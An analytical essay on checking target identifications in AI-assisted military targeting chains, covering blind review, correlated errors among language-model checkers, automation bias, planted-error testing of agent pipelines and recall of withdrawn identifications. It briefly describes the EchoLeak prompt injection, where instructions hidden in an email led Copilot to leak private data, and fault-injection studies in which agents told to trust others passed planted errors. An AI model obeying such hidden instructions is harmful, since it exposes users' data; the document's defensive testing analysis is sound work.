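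An analyst should start from the place when a target's function is in doubt, but from its name when the location is in doubt. In Belgrade, an analyst looking at the coordinates and a satellite image would have seen only an office block. A second person given only the directorate's name and address, and asked to find it without the first officer's maps, might have picked a different building.

An analyst will sometimes answer "cannot tell". If an analyst gives that answer for 60% of depots and 50% of food wholesalers (invented figures), its likelihood ratio is 1.2, so it is almost no evidence either way. It is still useful, because the staff then know that overhead images can't settle the question and that they need a source on the ground.

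Analysts may also guess the label from the request itself. If every site they receive comes from a target list that is 95% accurate, an analyst who always answers "military" will be right 95% of the time without looking at anything. Mixing in ordinary buildings removes this hint but gives analysts more sites to examine.

Unlike a blind analyst, a red team, a group assigned to attack a plan or a conclusion, knows the claim. It can therefore search for facts that would refute it, such as a food company registered at the depot's address. But if the team is ordered to argue against every target, its objection has a likelihood ratio of 1. It would object to a real depot too, so only the evidence it finds should count. A red team also takes longer than a blind analyst, so it makes sense to use one only when the blind answer disagreed with the file or was "cannot tell".

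Some evidence on blind review comes from language models. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, describes a pilot from his or her own earlier work, which has not been peer-reviewed, in which agents that could see earlier conclusions simply confirmed them. In the main experiment, three models reviewed documents with planted errors, sometimes without seeing the instructions the documents were written to follow. Withholding the instructions raised the combined score for accuracy and completeness by 2 to 3 percentage points for the two weaker reviewers and not at all for the strongest. These differences are weak support for blind review because Song did not test whether they could be due to chance. Hiding instructions is also not quite the same as hiding a conclusion.

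### At approval

Unlike most people earlier in the chain, a commander has the authority to stop a strike. But the commander usually works from the package, and rereading it adds no evidence about the building. *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL*, an article on international humanitarian law, argues that a poor understanding of intelligence analysis can lead to wrong conclusions about how certain an identification is. Steps that could have corrected the problem are then not taken.

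Commanders also have little time to check strike requests. About 340 strikes a day were reported in the war on Iran. At that rate, spending two minutes on each request would take more than eleven hours a day. Several commanders can share this work, but two minutes is hardly enough to read a request, let alone question it.

A better use of the commander's authority is to order a blind re-identification of a few randomly chosen requests. If 5% of the identifications are wrong and the blind check detects 90% of those, checking ten requests a day has about a 96% chance of catching at least one error within a week. This would not protect targets outside the sample, but the commander would soon learn that the earlier checks were letting errors through. Some flags would be false, so the staff would have to investigate each one before drawing that conclusion.

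### Just before the strike

The last look can show things that aren't in any file, such as customers at the loading bay. But half an hour of video for each of 340 targets a day takes 170 hours, or about seven drones watching around the clock. A cruise missile strike may happen with no aircraft overhead.

The crew will also probably know what the target is supposed to be. If they have been told it is a depot, they will look for civilians nearby and may not ask whether it is a depot. Anyone who has doubts by then may have too little time to resolve them, as with the last telephone call before the Belgrade bombing. A last look works best when the crew has a short list of observations that would stop the strike and permission to stop it themselves.

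For a fixed building, staff can avoid some of this pressure by taking the "last" look a day early, when an objection causes only a delay. A mobile launcher may move during that day, so its last look has to come shortly before the weapon is released.

### A thousand candidates

We can compare these arrangements numerically using the copying formula from the earlier section. As before, there are 1,000 candidates, of whom 50 are wrongly identified and 950 correctly identified. Anyone who takes a fresh look objects to 90% of the wrong identifications and mistakenly objects to 10% of the correct ones.

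In the first arrangement, four reviewers read each file in turn, but each copies the earlier conclusion 90% of the time and so objects to only 9% of wrong identifications and 1% of sound ones. If one objection is enough to stop a candidate, the four together stop

50 × (1 − 0.91⁴) ≈ 16 wrong identifications

950 × (1 − 0.99⁴) ≈ 37 sound ones

A single reviewer who always takes a fresh look stops 45 of the wrong identifications and 95 of the correct ones. The table also includes two arrangements with four reviewers who all take fresh looks and make unrelated mistakes.

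| Arrangement | Fresh looks | Wrong ones stopped | Sound ones stopped | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four reviewers who copy 90% of the time | 400 | 16 | 37 | 34 |
| One independent reviewer | 1,000 | 45 | 95 | 5 |
| Four independent reviewers, one objection stops a candidate | 4,000 | 50 | 327 | Fewer than 1 |
| Four independent reviewers, two objections needed | 4,000 | 50 | 50 | Fewer than 1 |

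The four copying reviewers read 4,000 files between them but examine the evidence only 400 times. Roughly 30% of their objections are correct, about the same as for the independent reviewer, but they raise too few objections.

The age check described above, which independently examines each of the 300 old records once, would catch 36 of the 40 errors among them and wrongly stop 26 sound candidates. That is more than twice as many errors as the copying reviewers catch, with fewer false alarms and 100 fewer independent examinations. The advantage depends on the invented assumption that most errors are in old records, but an armed force could test this assumption on its own files.

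#### What the false alarms cost

The single independent check stops 29 more wrong identifications than the four copying reviewers do, but it also stops 58 more correct ones, which is two additional false alarms for each additional error caught. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens to a candidate after an objection.

If staff drop every candidate that draws an objection, they lose a tenth of their sound targets. If they take a second independent look at the 140 candidates that the single reviewer stopped, they recover about 85 of the 95 sound ones. They also wrongly release 4 or 5 of the 45 errors, so approved misidentifications rise from 5 to about 9 or 10. Adding the second look is probably the best arrangement for an organisation that needs most of its targets, but not for one that wants as few errors as possible.

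The harm from a delay also differs between targets. Bombing a warehouse a day late may make no difference, but a missile launcher that escapes because of a false alarm may kill soldiers or civilians on the attacker's own side the next morning. A missed error, by contrast, harms the people inside the wrongly identified building. On the figures above, the independent check is worthwhile if striking a wrong target is more than twice as bad as delaying a strike on a sound one. That would be hard to deny for a warehouse but could be disputed for the launcher.

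The people who set up the checks get a complaint about every false alarm from the planner whose target was delayed, but a wrongly identified building may never appear in the attacker's records as a mistake. An organisation that adjusts its checks in response to complaints will therefore tend to make them too lenient.

People also learn to dismiss objections when false alarms are frequent. About two thirds of the independent reviewer's objections are wrong, even though the reviewer is right 90% of the time. If busy staff overrule half of the objections without looking, the number of errors stopped falls from 45 to about 22. The problem grows as errors become rarer. At one wrong identification in 900, the minimum rate from the 1999 air campaign, the same reviewer would raise about 100 false alarms for each error found. Blind checks of everything would then be hard to justify, and it would matter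 more to select candidates for checking by age, sourcing or the number of likely civilians.

### Repairs that researchers have tested

The calculations assume that an objection stops the candidate. Xie and colleagues tested what happens in a group of agents when it doesn't. They measured how a false claim spreads and built a program that checks every message between the agents before delivery.

The program splits each message into single claims and compares them with a store of confirmed ones. It passes claims that agree with the store and returns those that contradict it to the agent that wrote them, along with the conflicting evidence. It treats claims that do neither as uncertain. The fastest mode passes uncertain claims on with a warning and never adds them to the store. The balanced mode verifies only those from the agents whose output has the most influence, and the strict mode verifies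 all of them.

| Method | Final output free of the planted claim | Free of the claim and usable | Thousand tokens per usable clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own work | 32% | 32% | 13 |
| Fastest mode | 89% | 88% | 21 |
| Balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 31 |
| Strict mode | 94% | 93% | 58 |

Verifying every uncertain claim used nearly twice as many tokens (the words or parts of words by which language-model providers usually charge) as verifying only the influential agents' claims, but raised the share of clean outputs by one percentage point. In these tests, the location of a check therefore mattered more than the number of claims it covered.

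Some results were weaker than the averages, which combine two kinds of error: plain false statements, which seldom affected the outcome anyway, and statements worded to seem authoritative. Against the latter, self-review kept between 1% and 19% of outputs clean, depending on the framework. The message-checking program was also less reliable in LangGraph, where a coordinator directs the other agents. In one set of runs there, its fastest mode kept only 58% of outputs clean, compared with 86% for its balanced mode. This fits the earlier finding that errors at the coordinator do the most damage.

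The researchers removed one part of the program at a time to see how much each contributed. When the program could still detect false claims but not block them or send them back, only 3.1% of outputs were clean, compared with 2.2% without any protection. This version also used more tokens than any other in that test. The reported warnings at Minab raise the same concern, that detection does little without blocking, although officers can act on a warning in ways these agents may not.

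Two other safeguards in the study, one that checks whole messages and one that restricts which agent may act next, show the opposite failure. They kept 79% and 76% of outputs clean, but only 11% and 16% of runs ended with an output that was both clean and usable, because the safeguards mostly stopped the work. A supplier could truthfully report only the higher pair of figures, so a buyer should ask for both pairs, just as a commander needs to know how many sound targets a check stops.

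Xie and colleagues also found that a correction faced an average of 1.0 contaminated round of work at the second step, 2.9 at the fourth and 3.9 at the sixth. In a targeting chain, a late objection would have to reach the package, the harm estimate and the draft order, any of which might keep the old label.

A more basic limit is that the program treats its knowledge base as true. Xie and colleagues verified claims against one they had built themselves. If a designer used a target database instead, the program would trace a mistaken "ammunition depot" label to an official record and mark it as confirmed. It could still catch an agent that changed "warehouse" to "depot" along the way, but its high success rates do not apply to errors already in the database.

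#### Giving new evidence to one agent

Yu and colleagues asked where to add information in a group of agents. They retrieved documents relevant to each question and gave them to no agent, to the agents at the start, to all of them, or to a single agent chosen using earlier measurements of how changes spread through the group.

Supplying evidence to the single agent used 55% to 60% as many tokens as supplying it to all the agents. Accuracy rose by 4 percentage points on the largest of the three models, fell by 2 points on another, and fell further on the third. On all three models, the chosen agent gave better results than the agents at the start. So an early position is not necessarily the best one, and the evidence has to reach an agent that can use it to change the answer.

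These runs show where extra evidence helps a group answer questions, but they contained no planted errors, so they don't show whether the same position would be best for removing a false claim. Another test in the same paper is somewhat closer to that problem. The researchers disabled some of the agents, which reduced accuracy to about 17%, and then restored only one. When they chose that agent using their method for tracing errors, accuracy rose to about 31%, almost the 32% of an undamaged group. A disabled agent is a cruder fault than a plausible misidentification, but the result suggests that one well-placed repair can recover most of the loss.

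### A second language model as the checker

Buying a second model is much easier than finding a second source, so a supplier may offer a second model as an independent check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how far models differ in their mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third for random choice. On another set, answered by 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

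Kim and colleagues found that models made more closely matching mistakes when they came from the same company, but also when they were more accurate, even if they came from different companies. The researchers also used some models to grade others. The graders marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake, so they overrated models weaker than themselves. A more accurate model is therefore not necessarily a more independent checker.

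Newer models have not removed the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, to pick the better of two answers. Each was right about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones). For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent judges is

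n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

The same figures show what a second model's agreement is worth. If two models each err 8% of the time with a correlation of 0.56, the probability that both are wrong is

0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 0.048

When the first model is wrong, the second is also wrong about 60% of the time (0.048/0.08), compared with 8% if their errors were independent. When the first is right, the second agrees about 96% of the time. Agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 (0.96/0.60), compared with 11.5 (0.92/0.08) if the errors were independent.

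Adding weaker models to strong ones raises the effective number of independent models. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six leading ones, the number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8 because the two groups shared few errors. But a majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. A weak checker's errors may be more independent of the other models' errors but also more frequent.

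Checking with a different kind of software doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with two products called decision models, which also grade texts against written criteria. The two kinds made correlated errors, and the language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of these apparent errors may come from the human grades, since people had also disagreed about some of the texts.

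A second model can still find mistakes that the first one misses. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The mixed pair still missed more than 40% of the errors, so the 90% detection rate in the thousand-candidate example seems too high for a model that only reads documents.

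All of these studies gave the models the same text and compared their judgements of it. A second model could therefore help catch a summary that dropped "commercial storage not ruled out", if it also received the source note. But if both models read only a twelve-year-old note, the second model can't detect that the note's description of the building is out of date. Giving the same model a new photograph would be a more independent check of the building's use than giving the old note to a model from another company.

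### Software that notices and people who stop looking

Software may also catch errors that people miss. Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of CNA, an American research organisation that works for the military, argue this in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), drawing on an analysis of several thousand incidents. They say militaries should ask how AI can protect civilians as well as how to keep it from harming them. *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, also from CNA, sorts more than 2,000 incidents into twelve pathways to harm.

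Lewis and Ilachinski propose four kinds of alert. One would warn that the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one the crew were tracking. Another would compare the images used to estimate civilian harm with newer ones and point out differences, such as extra cars beside a building. A third would detect people entering the target area, and a fourth would recognise protective symbols like the red cross. The Australian military has already tried symbol recognition in field experiments.

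The argument for such software is strong where people make mistakes because they are tired or fixated. A crew concentrating on a target may overlook someone at the edge of the picture, while a program can examine every frame. It can also compare old and new images of a thousand sites, which few staffs have time to do. The alert for swapped vehicles directly addresses one cause of misidentification.

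These are proposals, not measured results, and their value depends on the details of each case. At Minab, the walls and entrances changed years before the strike, so a program that compared last month's image with this week's would have found nothing new. It would have needed the image analysts used for the original classification. Protective symbols would not have helped with a school or an embassy that displayed none. Lewis and Ilachinski warn that no solution removes the risk to civilians entirely.

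Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the opposite danger, that people may spend less time checking information because they believe the system "already cross-checks everything". This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a computer produces. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also note that operators generally do not yet have tools to warn them when an AI system's output is more likely to be wrong.

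Both arguments can be right, and a small calculation shows when the software does more good than harm. Suppose that reviewers working alone catch 50% of wrong identifications and a new program catches 40%, with unrelated misses. If the reviewers keep looking as carefully as before, the two together catch

1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 70%

If the program makes the reviewers half as effective, the total is 55%, still an improvement. If they approve everything the program doesn't flag, the total is 40%, and the armed force would have done better without the program. The program stops helping once the reviewers' own catch rate falls to about 17%. Testing the program alone can't show which case applies, so a tester has to measure people and software together.

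Requiring reviewers to record their own identification before they see the program's result can help maintain their effort, because they can't simply adopt that result. This takes more time than reviewing only the flagged cases and gives up much of the saving that made the software attractive, but that seems reasonable for a fixed site with no urgent reason to strike.

### The historical errors

The right check is easier to choose once the error is known, so the table below shows only which checks could have caught each error, assuming someone acted on the result. The last look in Kabul also depended on image quality. Margulies (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites the Air Force inspector general's conclusion that a lack of high-resolution video played a role in that strike.

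| Case | Error | Check that could have caught it | Check that would probably have missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | A civilian airliner labelled as a fighter, with track numbers possibly confused | Matching: keep "airliner" open as a rival, and read the altitude from the aircraft's position and not its old track number | A slow re-identification by other analysts, since the captain had less than five minutes |
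| Belgrade, 1999 | The embassy's building taken for the supply directorate | Before drafting: have a second person find the directorate from its name, using other sources | A last look from the air, because both were office buildings |
| Kabul, 2021 | An aid worker's car taken for an attacker's | Before drafting: ask analysts who had not heard the suspicion to explain the day's stops, and find out who used the office | More hours of watching by the same team |
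| Minab, 2026 | A school still recorded as a naval facility | Reading the record: hold back the old classification until someone compares it with a recent image | A check of the coordinates, which were accurate |

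## Testing the chain with planted errors and withdrawing a wrong identification

The catch rates in the thousand-candidate example were invented, so an armed force that wants real ones has to measure them. Testers can plant false identities, locations and tracks among correct cases, run the whole chain, including the people who review its output, and record which step catches each error. They should do this only in exercises or simulation, on a separate copy of the database, because a planted record that leaked into the live database would be a real and convincing upstream error.

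### Planting the errors

Testers need cases where they already know the truth, so buildings and vehicles in their own country are a good choice. They can record a food wholesaler's warehouse as an ammunition depot, merge the files of two men with similar names, change a site's coordinates to those of the office block next door, or swap the labels of two lorries as they pass under a bridge.

The test's difficulty depends on where the testers plant the error. If they alter one database and leave the correct answer in the others, reviewers have an easier task than those who checked the Belgrade target, whose databases shared one error. Testers should therefore also copy some false entries into every system that draws on the altered one. The correct answer should still be available somewhere, for example in a satellite image taken on a Friday, because reviewers can't catch an error without evidence.

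The reviewers shouldn't know which cases are false or how many there are. People who expect half the files to be wrong will read them more carefully than usual, so the test would overstate how many errors they normally catch.

Testers also have to confirm that each error entered the chain. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disturbed the messages between agents in a study of more than 29,000 runs, and counted a fault only if it reached the receiving agent. If no planner in the exercise asks for supply sites near the planted depot, no step has caught the error, and counting it as caught would make the chain look safer than it is.

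### Catches, escapes and false alarms

A step's catch rate is the share of planted errors it stops, out of those that reach it. The escape rate is the share of all planted errors that pass every check and receive approval. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the checks stop. The table shows invented results for 60 planted errors mixed with 540 sound cases.

| Step | Errors reaching it | Errors caught | Catch rate | Sound cases stopped |
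|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software checks of records and tracks | 60 | 18 | 30% | 27 |
| Vetting | 42 | 21 | 50% | 16 |
| Legal review | 21 | 1 | 5% | 2 |
| Civilian-harm estimate | 20 | 5 | 25% | 5 |
| Approval | 15 | 3 | 20% | 4 |
| Whole chain | 60 | 48 | 80% | 54 |

Twelve of the planted errors (20%) escape, and the false-alarm rate is 10%. Because the test is small, the true escape rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 32% (95% confidence interval).

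The lawyers' 5% doesn't mean they worked badly, since their task is to review the target with its function taken as given. The approver's 20% is hard to compare with the 50% for vetting, because the earlier checks had already removed the easiest errors to spot. For a fair comparison, testers could send a few planted errors straight to the approver.

The overall rate can hide large differences between kinds of error. Suppose the testers planted 20 wrong identities, 20 wrong locations and 20 swapped tracks, and that ten of the wrong identities escaped but only one of each of the others. If 80% of the errors in real operations are wrong identities, the escape rate to expect there is

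0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5% = 41%

This is twice the rate in the test. Nobody knows the real mix of errors for certain, so testers should report the escape rate for each kind separately.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose instead that none of the 60 errors escapes. If the true escape rate is r, and each error is a separate trial, the chance of this result is (1 − r)⁶⁰. Testers can find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with it by setting that chance to 5%:

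r = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

A chain that approves about one wrong identification in twenty would therefore still pass such a test 5% of the time. The result rules out higher rates with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. With 300 planted errors, all caught, the limit falls to 1%. When every planted error is caught, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number planted, so showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 planted errors. If all 20 swapped tracks are caught, the rate for that kind of error could still be as high as 14%.

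These limits hold only if the planted errors resemble real ones and differ from one another. If testers make all 60 by changing "food wholesaler" to "ammunition depot" in the same field, one simple rule could catch them all, and the clean result would be little evidence that the chain catches merged files or swapped tracks.

Testing with randomly chosen errors also measures only average performance. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends testing the worst case separately, because a small change in a model's input can abruptly change its output. To test the worst case, a red team would study each error that got through and use what it learned to design the next one. The escape rate for these errors will be higher than for randomly chosen ones, and testers should not combine the two rates.

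### Why testing each step alone is not enough

A supplier could test each of the four agents in the depot chain separately and truthfully report perfect scores, because such tests compare an agent's output with its input without checking whether the input was true.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) says that, for military AI in general, technical measures of a module or system may not match how well it performs in operations. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes faults in groups of language-model agents that make the whole task fail even though each agent works correctly in isolation.

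The MAS-FIRE method injects 15 types of fault into a working group of agents. It alters the agents' instructions, rewrites an agent's output before the next agent reads it, or sends messages to the wrong place. Several of these faults would suit a targeting exercise, such as swapping location coordinates, replacing a fact with a plausible false one, or deleting the word "likely". Jia and colleagues then take the tasks that the group could do without the fault and measure what share it can still do with the fault.

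The most damaging fault was an instruction to trust another agent's output unconditionally. In MetaGPT, where the agents work in a fixed order, the score fell to 0%. Table-Critic, another system, has a judge agent that checks answers and sends faulty ones back. When the researchers told the judge to trust the answers and then planted errors in them, the system kept only 6% of its successes with GPT-5, but 71% with DeepSeek-V3, the weaker model. GPT-5 followed the instruction more closely, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and challenged the errors.

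A designer could cause the same problem with a reasonable-sounding instruction such as "treat the target database as authoritative", so testers should run the chain with the exact instructions it will use in operations. The MAS-FIRE experiments covered programming, questions about tables and online shopping, with older models and no human reviewers, so the scores themselves don't carry over to targeting.

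Jia and colleagues also record how often the agents notice a fault, how often they then correct it, and how often the task succeeds. A targeting test needs the same distinctions. A reviewer who writes "imagery old" in a comment has noticed the planted error, but the error still counts as an escape if the target goes forward.

Testers can't rely on the software's own alarms to find these failures. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 20.7% of the failures with complete detection records produced no immediate failure signal. When part of a message was missing, the figure was 76.2%, because the rest still looked normal. A source note missing its last sentence would also look normal.

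*AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar difference in how agents handle tool faults. It gave five agent configurations ten tests for each type of fault. They passed an average of 8.6 to 10 tests when a tool failed to run properly, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when it returned poor-quality data. Some of the models were small or dated, but the result is still relevant here because an outdated database entry is a data fault and doesn't produce an error message.

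*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* reports that, when errors were planted between agents, letting agents challenge one another and adding an inspector recovered up to 96.4% of the errors that faulty agents made. An inspector could find those errors by comparing the agents' responses with the task, but this would not work for an error in the database itself.

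### What military test rules ask for

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the American rules for operational tests of AI-enabled systems, which examine how well a system works in realistic use. It tells testers to consider each AI model and the combined outcomes of all the models. They must keep test data that the developers never see and that allows for erroneous inputs. They must also evaluate the people and the software together, including whether users recognise unexpected behaviour.

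A planted-error test of a whole targeting chain would fit these rules well. But the manual expressly excludes generative AI, which includes language models, until test procedures for it mature. Its rules therefore suit a model that recognises buildings in satellite images, but not the agents that turn the model's output into a target package. The department's guidebook for tests during development calls for results at component, subsystem, full-system and mission level. It also leaves most of the detail on generative AI to future editions, and describes testing of such systems as "still in its infancy". NATO does not appear to have published a comparable manual for linked AI agents.

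Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, reports that Agent Network will undergo rigorous testing and operational evaluation, but no escape rate for it or for Maven appears to be public. According to a 2026 War on the Rocks commentary, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which include Agent Network, and has not commented on their status.

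The same commentary describes two policies that make such testing harder. A Pentagon board can waive testing requirements that are not set by statute, and the department must adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. A new model may handle a doubtful record differently from the old one, so each replacement needs a new test. Planting 300 errors and having human reviewers check them within a month would be a lot of work. The office that wrote the manual may also have fewer people to do it. An article republished by SoylentNews cites a Brennan Center report that Defense Secretary Hegseth halved the office's staff.

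### Withdrawing an identification

Staff sometimes learn that an identification is false only after other steps have used it. They then have to correct the database entry and also find and suspend every summary, set of coordinates, package, order and approval that depends on it.

Jon Doyle described a way to do this in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979). His program stores each statement with the reasons for it, called justifications, and each justification lists the other statements it needs. The program accepts a statement as long as at least one of its justifications holds, and marks it as "out" when none does. If someone withdraws a statement, the program checks whether everything that depended on it still has another justification.

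A justification can also require the absence of contrary evidence. The depot entry could read "ammunition depot, according to the old report, unless someone has since observed civilian use". When an analyst enters the photograph of the Friday queue as an observation of civilian use, the identification immediately loses its support, and nobody has to order a recall.

The table applies the method to the invented depot after staff withdraw the old record. It adds intercepted calls, which show that the brigade collects supplies somewhere in the district.

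| Item | What supports it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The building is an ammunition depot | The old record | Falls |
| The building stands at these coordinates | The old record, or the recent satellite image | Survives on the image |
| The brigade collects supplies in the district | The depot's function, or the intercepted calls | Survives on the calls |
| Striking the building would slow the brigade | The depot's function and the brigade's use of the district | Falls |
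| Legal finding, choice of weapon, harm estimate | The depot's function, among other things | Fall |
| Draft order | The package and the legal finding | Falls |
| Approval | The request, with everything behind it | Falls |

A statement that survives the withdrawal may deserve less confidence than before. Suppose the claim about the district started at even odds, and the record and the calls had likelihood ratios of 9 and 3. Together they raised its probability to 96% (27 to 1). Without the record, it is 75% (3 to 1). Doyle's program only marks statements as accepted or not accepted, so staff have to recalculate the confidence themselves.

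The result also depends on whether the list of justifications is accurate. The target package claimed two supporting sources because an agent had counted an image of the roof as evidence for the building's function. If the dependency record repeats that mistake, the software will keep the "ammunition depot" identification after the old report is withdrawn. Zhou and colleagues found a related limit when they tried to restore damaged evidence in groups of agents. They could recover the information if an unaffected path to it remained, but not if the same fault had reached every path.

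A wrong identification could also survive the withdrawal of the original report if later records support each other in a circle. Suppose a clerk updates the depot's entry with the words "confirmed by target package". The entry and the package now support each other, so each would still have a justification after the report is withdrawn. Doyle's method avoids this by accepting only support that leads back to something outside the circle.

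In an emergency, staff should suspend everything downstream of the wrong identification, then restore the items that pass review. This may delay a sound target by an hour, but checking each item first could leave a false order active for that hour. Staff should not delete the suspended items, since an investigator will need to see what they contained.

### What defeats a recall

A dependency record can only find items that someone has linked to the original claim. If an officer exports the package to slides or sends it to an ally, the copy has no link back. A correction in the main database won't reach it, just as the 2019 remarks about Minab did not reach the targeting process.

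Paraphrases of a wrong identification are harder to find than copies. The approval request for the invented depot describes it as "the confirmed depot supplying the brigade", without the record's number or the source's name. A search for "depot" would find this request, but could miss a harm estimate that relies on the identification without mentioning the depot. Each agent would therefore have to attach to its output the identifiers of all the statements it used.

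Even a small share of missing links can make a recall incomplete. If 12 items depend directly on a withdrawn identification and the chain records each link correctly 95% of the time, the chance that the recall finds all 12 is 0.95¹² ≈ 54%. If the items form a sequence, with each linked only to the one before, a single missing link causes the recall to miss that item and every item after it.

A withdrawn claim can also survive in an agent's memory. Some agents save notes between tasks, and an agent in the middle of a long task still has the old entry in its context after someone corrects the database. Either agent may then write "ammunition depot" into a new package dated after the correction. Clearing the notes and restarting the affected tasks should solve this if staff know which agents read the entry. Researchers have tested this problem less than others. MAS-FIRE's two memory faults deprive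 an agent of information rather than leaving a false claim in its memory. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) does not yet cover memory faults.

Once a strike order has gone out, someone has to correct the database and also reach the crew or unit that will fire, tell them plainly to stop, and get an acknowledgement. The last telephone call before the Belgrade bombing got through, but the staff later said they had understood it differently from the caller. A standard recall message that names the target, states that its identification is withdrawn and orders a halt would make that kind of misunderstanding less likely. No message can stop the strike after the weapon's last point of recall, so every order should state when that point comes.

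Testers can measure withdrawal in the same exercise as the planted errors. In the invented test, 12 false targets were approved. The exercise staff could announce that all 12 identifications are wrong and, an hour later, count how many orders, summaries and agents' notes still contain them. They should also count the sound items that the withdrawal suspended by mistake.

### The logs an investigator needs

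After a real strike, an investigator has to trace the error without a planted answer to check against. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the information this requires, drawing on methods from aviation and other fields that investigate accidents. It groups the causes into the system's design, its surroundings, and errors in how the agent handled its input. For the depot, these might be an instruction to trust the database, the outdated record, and the second agent's failure to report the queue.

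Above all, they recommend keeping complete inputs and outputs for every component, including the ordinary code that connects a model to its tools. The table applies their list to the depot chain and adds a row for the people who read the output.

| Question | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|
| What did the first agent read? | The database entry as it stood at that moment, with the time |
| Did a later agent receive the doubt about commercial storage? | The full input and output of each step |
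| Why did it leave the doubt out? | The model's written reasoning, where it exists |
| Would the same chain do it again? | The model's version and settings, its instructions and the connecting code |
| Who relied on the result? | A record of what each person opened, when, and what they approved |

The database has to keep its old versions so that an investigator can see what it contained at the time of a strike. If someone corrects the entry the next morning and the old version is lost, the investigator will find a food wholesaler on file, and the agent will seem to have made up a depot.

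Ezell and colleagues consider a model's written reasoning especially useful for finding false assumptions, but note that it does not always match how the model reached its answer. An investigator can test an explanation by changing the suspect input and running the step again. This requires the same version of the model and the same settings.

Without these records, investigators may be unable to tell why an agent failed. In 2025 researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by hiding instructions in an email. Ezell and colleagues could not determine from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. The two explanations call for different repairs. An investigator of the depot chain would face the same uncertainty if an agent dropped "commercial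 storage not ruled out", because the agent may never have received the phrase or may have cut it for length.

Complete logs are also long. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* records messages between agents and calls to models and tools, but it does not rank likely causes, so users still have to inspect the traces themselves. *Aegis* (2026) may help automate this work. It provides 9,533 agent runs labeled with the faulty agent and the type of error, which developers could use to train and test tracing software.

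Organisations also have to keep the logs long enough. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and they recommend longer periods where incidents would be more severe. Thirty days would be far too short for targeting, because families or journalists may take months to establish that a strike hit the wrong building. The history of the identification has to be kept even longer. The important remarks at Minab were more than six years old when the missiles hit, so a database should keep each label's source and change history for as long as anyone can use that label to propose a target.
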